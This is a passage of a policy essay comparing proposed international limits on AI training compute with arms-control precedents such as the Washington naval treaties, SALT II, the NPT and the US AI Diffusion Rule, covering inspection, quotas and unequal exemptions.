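Inspectors could instead try to make prohibited training impractical. Chips training a large model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust its parameters, but chips running a finished text model can work in separate groups and send out little more than the text of their answers. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups.

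At 40 per cent utilisation, one such group would need about 229 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, compared with seven hours for the whole site in the earlier example. A group of 80 chips would need about a year. Inspectors would therefore have months to notice a run that used the same group continuously. Three per cent of the year's computation might still be unaccounted for, but the operator could no longer easily use it to train one large model.

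Classifying the work could raise an alarm within seconds, letting inspectors respond to a prohibited run while it is still small. A yearly balance may not reveal the run until long after the developer has copied the model elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think classification from power use alone is likely to be difficult against a determined government. Temporary access to the operator's code would make it easier, because inspectors could record examples of known kinds of work.

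They consider network limits more promising because these limits need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. MIRI's draft restricts research into training with slower connections, but the limits would become less effective if developers found ways to do it anyway.

Network limits of this kind also cannot apply to a site permitted to do a large training run, because the run needs the fast connections. An agreement could confine permitted runs to a few dedicated sites and divide all other large sites into small groups. Inspectors with recomputation equipment could then concentrate on the dedicated sites, and training that used many groups at the other sites would be suspicious whatever its stated purpose. The dedicated sites would still be ready for use in a breakout, which is a reason to keep them few and no larger than the permitted runs require.

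### Three ways to ration permitted runs

Negotiators could limit the number of permitted runs, limit their total computation, or decide each application separately. The proposals above do not compare these options, so the comparison below is original analysis and uses invented limits.

| Design | What inspectors can count | How a party could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten runs a year | Runs as they start | Make each run enormous, or train several models in one run |
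| 5 × 10^25 FLOP a year | Computation spent on declared training | Spend the whole budget on one model, or record training as other work |
| Case-by-case approval | Applications and approvals | Give a general model a medical label, or trade approvals with a rival |

A quota of runs would let inspectors give each permitted run a number, a fixed site and dates. Any other training run above the ceiling would then be illegal, much as a tagging system makes any untagged missile illegal. The agreement would have to define a run carefully. MIRI's draft counts a large search for the best training settings as a training run, and such a search may produce many models. A developer could also claim that a successful run had failed and ask to repeat it, so inspectors would need to see the models from any run reported as a failure.

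A FLOP budget avoids some of these arguments, because it makes no difference whether a developer divides the computation into two runs or 20. But a developer could spend all 5 × 10^25 FLOP on a single model, at 50 times the ceiling. Measurement errors also matter more, because an error of 3 per cent in this budget is 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for another run above the ceiling. If governments could save unused FLOP for later years, they could combine it into a much larger run.

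Case-by-case approval lets experts consider the data, methods and security of each project. It is the only design that could respond to a new danger without changing the agreement, but it sets no limit on the total amount of training approved. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could trade approvals for each other's doubtful projects, or veto harmless projects to hold back a competitor. Publishing each decision, with its reasons and the size of the training run, would make both practices easier to notice.

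The designs work better in combination, as the purpose rule and the one-tonne limit do for Schedule 1 chemicals. An agreement could require approval for each run, allow ten runs a year and limit each to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If developers used the whole quota, they would perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but no model would be trained with more than five times the ceiling. This would limit the harm if an official wrongly approved a run labelled as medical. The limit on each run would also have to fall as training methods improved. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP two years from now would achieve as much as a run of 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP today.

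## Exemptions that favour one side

The same quota of ten permitted training runs a year would be worth more to a country with several leading AI companies than to a country with none. An agreement can also explicitly give one party a larger allowance than another. Governments have accepted smaller allowances in return for other benefits.

### Three tons for every five

The Washington Treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five it allowed Britain or the United States. It allowed France and Italy even less, 175,000 tons each (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The London treaty of 1930 extended unequal limits to smaller warships.

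| Category | United States (tons) | Britain (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan's share of the American figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships and battlecruisers, 1922 | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers, 1922 | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers, 1930 | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers, 1930 | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers, 1930 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
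| Submarines, 1930 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

Japan's chief delegate in 1922, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, saw that a treaty would also shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Without a treaty, Japan might have ended up with a worse ratio, because the United States could afford to outbuild it.

Japan also asked for limits on British and American bases in the western Pacific. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* reports that the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, agreed because he believed Congress would never pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines. Under Article XIX, the three governments promised not to build new bases or fortifications on specified islands. A fleet loses much of its strength when it fights thousands of miles from its dockyards, so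 Japan was probably the strongest naval power in its own waters despite its lower ratio. The freeze exempted Hawaii, and it bound Britain only east of the 110th meridian, so Britain could still fortify Singapore.

Many Japanese officers thought the ratio was too low. Their planners assumed that an attacking fleet needed to be one and a half times as strong as the defending fleet. With 60 per cent of the American tonnage, Japan would face a fleet 1.67 times as large as its own, but with 70 per cent the figure would fall to 1.43. Japan therefore asked for 70 per cent in 1930 and got 69.75 per cent of the combined American tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The naval staff still objected to the ratio for heavy cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi overrode them, and a nationalist shot him that November.

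On 29 December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington Treaty. The deadline for ending it at the first opportunity was two days later. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that his government wanted to end the ratio system. Japan demanded a common upper limit for every navy and complained of its "inferior ratio", according to *Full Security*, a press report from the time in Papers Past. Britain and the United States refused, and Japan left the next naval conference in January 1936. The historian Stephen Pelz, cited by the U.S. Naval Institute, dates the start of the naval race that ended at Pearl Harbor to the failure of that conference.

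The unequal ratios gave opponents of the treaties an easy grievance, but they do not fully explain Japan's exit. Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931 and had growing ambitions in China, so its navy might have rejected any limit that kept it from outbuilding its rivals. Japan also gave up a term that favoured it, because the American promise not to fortify Guam and the Philippines expired with the treaty.

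### How the naval treaties made inequality tolerable

The 1930 treaty compensated Japan for its low ratio in heavy cruisers by giving it higher ratios in other categories, including as many submarines as the United States, and by delaying three American heavy cruisers. The United States planned to complete 15 heavy cruisers, totalling 150,000 tons, by 1935, but the treaty barred it from completing the sixteenth before 1936, the seventeenth before 1937 or the eighteenth before 1938. Until 1936 Japan could therefore have 72 per cent of the American tonnage of heavy cruisers, although the treaty's limits gave it only 60 per cent.

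Britain and the United States disagreed about cruisers. Britain wanted many light ones to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, heavier ones for the long distances of the Pacific. The treaty, as reproduced by NavWeaps, let the United States give up any of its last three heavy cruisers, each of about 10,000 tons, and build 15,166 tons of light cruisers for each one. If it exchanged all three, its total cruiser tonnage would be 338,998, against 339,000 for Britain. The negotiators evidently chose this rate so that the United States could have either more heavy cruisers or the same total tonnage as Britain.

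All three navies could also transfer tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, up to 10 per cent of the allowance for the category that gained it. This let each government build more of the type it valued more, but other countries had to check two totals that could change.

France and Italy had not accepted the limits on smaller warships, so Britain worried that they would build while it could not. Article 21, known as the *escalator clause*, therefore let any of the three limited navies exceed its allowance if it thought that new ships built by an outside power materially affected its security. That navy had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, and they could then make proportionate increases.

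If Britain had responded to French submarines by adding 15,000 tons of destroyers, a tenth of its allowance, the United States could also have added 15,000 tons and Japan 10,550, so the ratio between the three countries would not have changed. In 1936 Britain used the clause to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

The clause let Britain accept a limit that some of its rivals had refused, without having to abandon the whole treaty if those rivals built more ships. But it required no proof of a threat, since each government judged its own security. It was also useless to Japan, which objected to the ratio between the parties, because any increase under Article 21 would have preserved that ratio.

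The treaties allowed dissatisfied parties to seek a review or let the agreement expire. Under the Washington Treaty, a government could call a conference if a change of circumstances affected its naval security, but every party had to agree to an amendment. The treaty would run until the end of 1936 and then continue until one party gave two years' notice, which would end it for all five. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, regretted Japan's decision to end the treaty but acknowledged that any nation had the right not to renew one. The expiry date probably made the ratio easier for Japan to accept in 1922, because Japan was not accepting it forever. It also gave Japan a lawful way to leave once its government had turned against the treaty.

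### The 308 heavy missiles

American senators later objected to unequal numbers that favoured the Soviet Union. In 1972, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a five-year freeze on missile launchers, which let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054. American negotiators accepted this because their country had more bombers and was ahead in fitting several separately aimed warheads to one missile. Congress approved the freeze but, urged by Senator Henry Jackson, asked that no later treaty limit the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union.

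The second treaty, SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, therefore set equal totals. Each side could have 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. Each could choose its own mix of land-based missiles, submarine missiles and bombers within that total and several smaller caps on particular types of weapon.

SALT II banned new silos for heavy intercontinental missiles and banned converting other silos to hold them. The rule applied to both countries, but it allowed only the Soviet Union to keep a modern heavy missile force. The Soviet Union already had 308 launchers for such missiles, which it was filling with the SS-18. The United States had only 54, all for the old Titan II, and it could not replace those missiles with modern heavy ones.

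Critics worried about how many warheads the SS-18 could carry. Each missile could carry ten, so 308 of them could carry 3,080. Targeting each of the 1,054 American silos with two warheads would take 2,108. In theory, the Soviet Union could have attacked every American land-based missile using only its SS-18s and still had 972 of their warheads left.

The American government had several reasons to accept this. Its military had no plan to build a missile that large, and the treaty let each side develop one new type of lighter missile with up to ten warheads. Most American warheads were on submarines and bombers, which an attack on silos would not destroy. SALT II also limited the SS-18 to ten warheads, although the missile could have carried many more.

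The main compensation dated from a summit at Vladivostok in 1974. Soviet negotiators had wanted to count American aircraft that could reach the Soviet Union from Europe or from carriers, as well as British and French nuclear weapons. They gave up this demand when the United States stopped insisting on cuts to heavy missiles. Both exemptions were large, but nobody could compare them by a simple count, so critics in each country could say that their own side had conceded too much.

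The Backfire bomber raised another question of fairness. The Soviet Union said it was a medium-range aircraft and so fell outside a treaty on long-range weapons. American intelligence agencies disagreed among themselves about its range, which depended on how high and fast it flew, whether it refuelled in the air and whether its crew planned to return.

The two governments left the Backfire out of SALT II. Brezhnev instead gave Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give the aircraft the ability to strike the United States, including by refuelling it in flight, and would not increase production. He confirmed that the rate was 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States considered these commitments essential and had the right to build a comparable aircraft. Intelligence agencies could estimate production and look for refuelling equipment, but they could not observe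 how Soviet crews would use the bomber in a war.

The Senate never approved SALT II. In December 1979 its Armed Services Committee voted ten to none, with seven abstentions, to adopt a report opposing the treaty in its existing form. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate. The heavy missiles had made the treaty harder to defend, but the invasion ended any chance of approval. Both countries still observed most of the limits until 1986, when Ronald Reagan abandoned them.

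Later negotiators reduced the inequality. START I, signed in 1991, cut the Soviet allowance for heavy missiles in half, to 154. The Soviet Union again dealt with the Backfire bomber in a separate statement, this time promising to keep no more than 300 in its air force and 200 in its navy.

### Two classes of state

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China meet that definition. The treaty lets these five keep their weapons but bars every other member from having them. No country that became a nuclear power later can qualify as a nuclear-weapon state.

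Governments without nuclear weapons had reasons to accept this. Each gained a promise that its neighbours would not build the bomb either, and many also had an ally that promised to defend them. The treaty assured them of access to civil nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. That promise had no numbers or dates, so it was much harder to enforce than the duty not to acquire nuclear weapons.

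Industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan also worried that inspections would expose their commercial secrets while American companies kept theirs. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to put American civil nuclear plants under the same inspections, except for activities of direct significance to national security. The offer reduced the commercial disadvantage for countries without nuclear weapons, though it could not prevent the United States from acquiring such weapons, since it already had thousands.

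Several governments at first refused to accept the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanently, so it provided for a review every five years and a conference after 25 years to decide how long it should continue. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. States without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it expire, which left them with less leverage over the nuclear powers. Their frustration contributed to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017. None of the five recognised nuclear powers has joined it.

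Scher and colleagues note that the NPT has near-universal membership and has probably kept down the number of nuclear powers. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew in 2003. India has long called the treaty discriminatory. Most members have complained about the inequality without leaving, presumably because having more nuclear-armed neighbours would be worse for them.

### When inspections expose too much

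An agreement with equal limits can still put one side at a disadvantage if inspections reveal more about it than about the other. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals seldom limit their weapons, even though both would save money, because of the monitoring required. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but the same information may help the other side win a war.

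The argument can be put in a simplified form. Let *d* be the least access that would reveal a significant violation, and *s* the most access that the inspected country can allow without endangering itself. The two sides can agree only if:

d ≤ s

If *d* is greater than *s*, no level of inspection satisfies both. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Full openness would have shown its enemies how weak it had become and where its leaders worked. Its fears had some basis, because American and British aircraft bombed Iraqi security and military sites in 1998.

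An exemption from inspection can help by keeping the most sensitive secrets out of view, which raises *s*. It works best if the exempt place is too small to hide an important violation, or if inspectors can measure what enters and leaves, as they might with naval reactor fuel.

If a major violation could take place at an exempt site, the exemption makes agreement harder. The other side might refuse to sign, or demand more access to other sites to make up for what it could not see. An exemption can also be unfair in practice if one country has many more sites of the exempt kind.

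The same dilemma would arise at data centres. MIRI's draft requires the technical body to pass every government's chip register to the United States and China. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in concentrating chips, because they are then easier to monitor and disable. But the draft also lets countries sabotage or bomb data centres as a last resort, and a country that holds the registers could use them to choose targets.

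Inspectors of supervised training runs would see a different kind of secret, because they would read the code. A company with a valuable secret method would have to show it to a rival's government or stop using it in such runs. The country with better methods would therefore have more to lose from the same inspection.

The draft allows lighter inspections at data centres that matter to national security, and the danger of this depends on the size of the site. At 40 per cent utilisation, a military site with 100 H100-equivalents would need about 290 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, while one with 100,000 would need about seven hours. Lighter inspections would carry little risk at the smaller site, but at the larger one they could let banned training go undetected. Negotiators could limit the size of the sites that qualify for lighter inspections.

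### Who gains from an equal ceiling

The United States has far more computing power than Europe. In *Pooling Europe's compute*, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) estimate that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the beginning of the year and the United States roughly 1.4 million, a ratio of about 11 to 1. If all confirmed and likely plans go ahead, they expect Europe to reach around 3.2 million by 2030 and the United States at least 19.4 million, or about 6 to 1.

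The available figure for China counts chips by ownership. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to China, or about 5.5 per cent. Epoch AI traces most of the rest to named companies, mainly large American ones, but 3.36 million belong to smaller or unknown owners, some of whom may be Chinese.

These counts cannot be combined because Epoch AI counts chips by owner, while the European study counts operating capacity by location and evidently leaves out much of what Epoch AI includes. Neither measures who uses the chips. An American company may own chips in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents, so negotiators of a treaty with national quotas would have to decide which country's quota those chips count towards.

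A low ceiling on training makes these differences matter less. The table shows how long a run of a given size would take on all the European or all the American capacity in Andersson Lipcsey and Negele's estimate, at 40 per cent utilisation. It assumes that every chip could work on the same run, which would be difficult in practice.

| Size of run | Europe, 123,000 H100-equivalents | United States, 1.4 million |
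|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 5.7 hours | 30 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.4 days | 5 hours |
| 10^27 FLOP | 238 days | 21 days |

Under MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, either the United States or Europe could complete the largest lawful run within a day, so extra chips would barely help either of them train a better model. Under a ceiling of 10^27, the United States could train the largest permitted model in three weeks, while Europe would need most of a year and every chip it had. The higher ceiling allows everyone to train larger models, but it mainly benefits countries with large chip stocks.

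Extra chips would still be valuable for running existing models, because the United States could serve more users or let a model spend longer on each problem. MIRI's draft lets the Executive Council limit the annual production of AI chips to replacements and modest growth. If the Council did so soon after the agreement began, it would roughly preserve the present ratios, including the European disadvantage that Andersson Lipcsey and Negele expect to shrink.

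A side with better training methods would also keep that advantage under an equal ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If better methods accounted for this whole lead and improved threefold each year, American developers would get as much from 10^24 FLOP as Chinese developers would from about 1.7 × 10^24. Some of the lead comes from larger training runs, so the advantage from methods alone is probably smaller.

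Existing models resemble the 308 heavy missiles, because the draft lets their owners keep them while preventing others from building equivalents. A company with a powerful private model could still sell access to it. A country without one could download a freely available model but could not train a new one above the ceiling. Openly released Chinese models would reduce this inequality, since anyone can run them.

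It is unclear whether an equal ceiling would favour the United States or China overall. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead as a drawback of their plan. China would no longer have to match American spending on ever larger training runs, but the United States would keep most of the chips and some of the best private models. Each government could reasonably think the other had gained more.

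### Two governments with a veto

MIRI's draft applies the same ceiling to every party, whereas the NPT exempts five states from its main prohibition. The inequality in the draft comes from the American and Chinese vetoes.

The two governments can veto other countries' projects as well as each other's. If a French hospital wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP, either government could block it, but no French inspector could block a training run in Texas or Beijing.

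Other countries could attend a review conference every three years and send recommendations to the Executive Council, which would not have to adopt them. The Council could also invite some of these countries to its discussions. But its two members could amend any part of the agreement on their own, and the amendment would take effect for every party. Scher and colleagues compare the Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members and no single government can veto its decisions.

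They defend the small Council on the grounds that it reflects power, that no agreement could work without the United States and China, and that fewer members can decide faster. They also expect that other states with great influence or leverage might negotiate seats. States that join without a seat would gain access to AI chips, which the draft denies to outsiders, and protection from the danger that motivates the agreement. This resembles the NPT's offer of civil technology, but it depends on other governments also fearing superintelligence.

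Taiwan would be in an especially awkward position because its factories make most of the world's AI chips, but China claims the island and would object to treating it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one under which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the NPT. Taiwan would then admit inspectors to its most valuable industry without having China's power to veto the rules.

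The withdrawal rules are formally the same for every party. A party that leaves must give 12 months' notice and then hand over or disable its large chip clusters and the machines that make advanced chips. The other parties could probably force a small country to comply, but they would have much more trouble with the United States or China, either of which could also veto a Council finding that it had broken the agreement.

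Some provisions of the naval treaties would work badly in a compute limit. An escalator clause would let the parties raise their training ceilings when an outsider trained a large model, so that they didn't fall behind. Britain could build more destroyers to offset French submarines, but training another dangerous model would add to the danger. The draft instead relies on sanctions and, ultimately, force against the outsider. An expiry date would reassure a government that dislikes its position, but it would also give developers a date to prepare for. The draft has no expiry date, so the review every three years is the main opportunity for other states to object.

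### Who would host an exempt project

If an agreement permitted a joint training project above the ceiling, every government would care where it took place. The host would have the chips on its territory and probably many of the trained staff. If it seized the site, it could start a prohibited run almost immediately. Other members might legally own a share of the project but be unable to stop this.

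If the site were in a third country, neither the United States nor China would control it, but the host would need protection from both. Scher and colleagues mention placing important AI infrastructure in third countries so that others could confiscate or destroy it if a party withdrew. They also suggest switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. A host could agree to such a switch, but it would have to trust that nobody would use it during an unrelated dispute.

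The project could also divide its chips among several countries, so that no country had enough for the whole run. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele study this kind of distributed training as a way for European countries to pool their chips and share the benefits of hosting them. But distributed training would also let a cheater combine small hidden clusters, so MIRI's draft restricts research on it.

A separate problem is who may use the finished model. If only the host could run it, the other members would have accepted a ceiling and financed one country's advantage. Giving every member a copy would be fairer but would make theft and misuse more likely. The project could instead keep the model at one guarded site and let members send it questions. Members would then need rules for dividing computing time, and would want assurance that the operator could not read their questions.

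### American quotas on chips for other countries

The United States has already tried to ration AI chips by country. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It was a unilateral export control, and it did not limit how many chips the United States itself could have.

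The rule divided the world into three groups:

| Group | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Few restrictions |
| Tier 2 | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and Saudi Arabia | National quotas, with exceptions |
| Tier 3 | About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, and Macau, including China and Russia | Almost none |

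A country in the middle group could import chips with a total processing performance of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. An H100 scores 15,824 on this measure, so the quota allowed about 50,000 of them. A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could double its country's quota.

Approved companies could exceed the national quota. A cloud company based in a Tier 1 country could install up to 7 per cent of its computing power in any one Tier 2 country and up to 25 per cent in all countries outside Tier 1 combined. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An approved company from a Tier 2 country could have the equivalent of about 320,000 advanced chips in one country by the end of 2027, far more than the national quota.

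The rule also had a de minimis exemption. A buyer outside Tier 3 could receive the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these chips did not count towards the national quota. The exemption was meant for universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses. But 30 buyers using it fully could import the equivalent of 51,000 H100s in one year, slightly more than the national quota for three years. The paragraph 37 exemption for nuclear material avoids this by counting small exempt amounts towards a national total.

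The American exemption was also about 100 times as large as the cluster limit in MIRI's draft. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,700 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 17 days. The rule was designed mainly to keep the most advanced AI development in the United States and partner countries and to stop China from obtaining chips indirectly, not to prevent every training run of that size.

NVIDIA said the rule would harm American innovation and competitiveness. Microsoft warned that it put many friendly countries in a second tier and might drive them to buy from China. The European Commission objected because only 10 of the EU's 27 members were in Tier 1, although goods move freely within the EU's single market. Supporters answered that, without national limits, companies might build the largest data centres in countries with weak security or close links to China.

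The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

The rule never fully took effect, so nobody knows whether its quotas would have worked or how many buyers would have abused the small-quantity exception. The objections do show how friendly governments reacted to unequal quotas they had no part in negotiating. The United States did not promise Poland and India that it would limit itself, and it gave them no vote on when their quotas would change. The Trump administration turned to individual deals, and in November 2025 it approved sales of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's newest chips to each of two companies, one Saudi and one Emirati. Those companies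 obtained chips without a national quota, but other countries had no published figure for how many they could expect.
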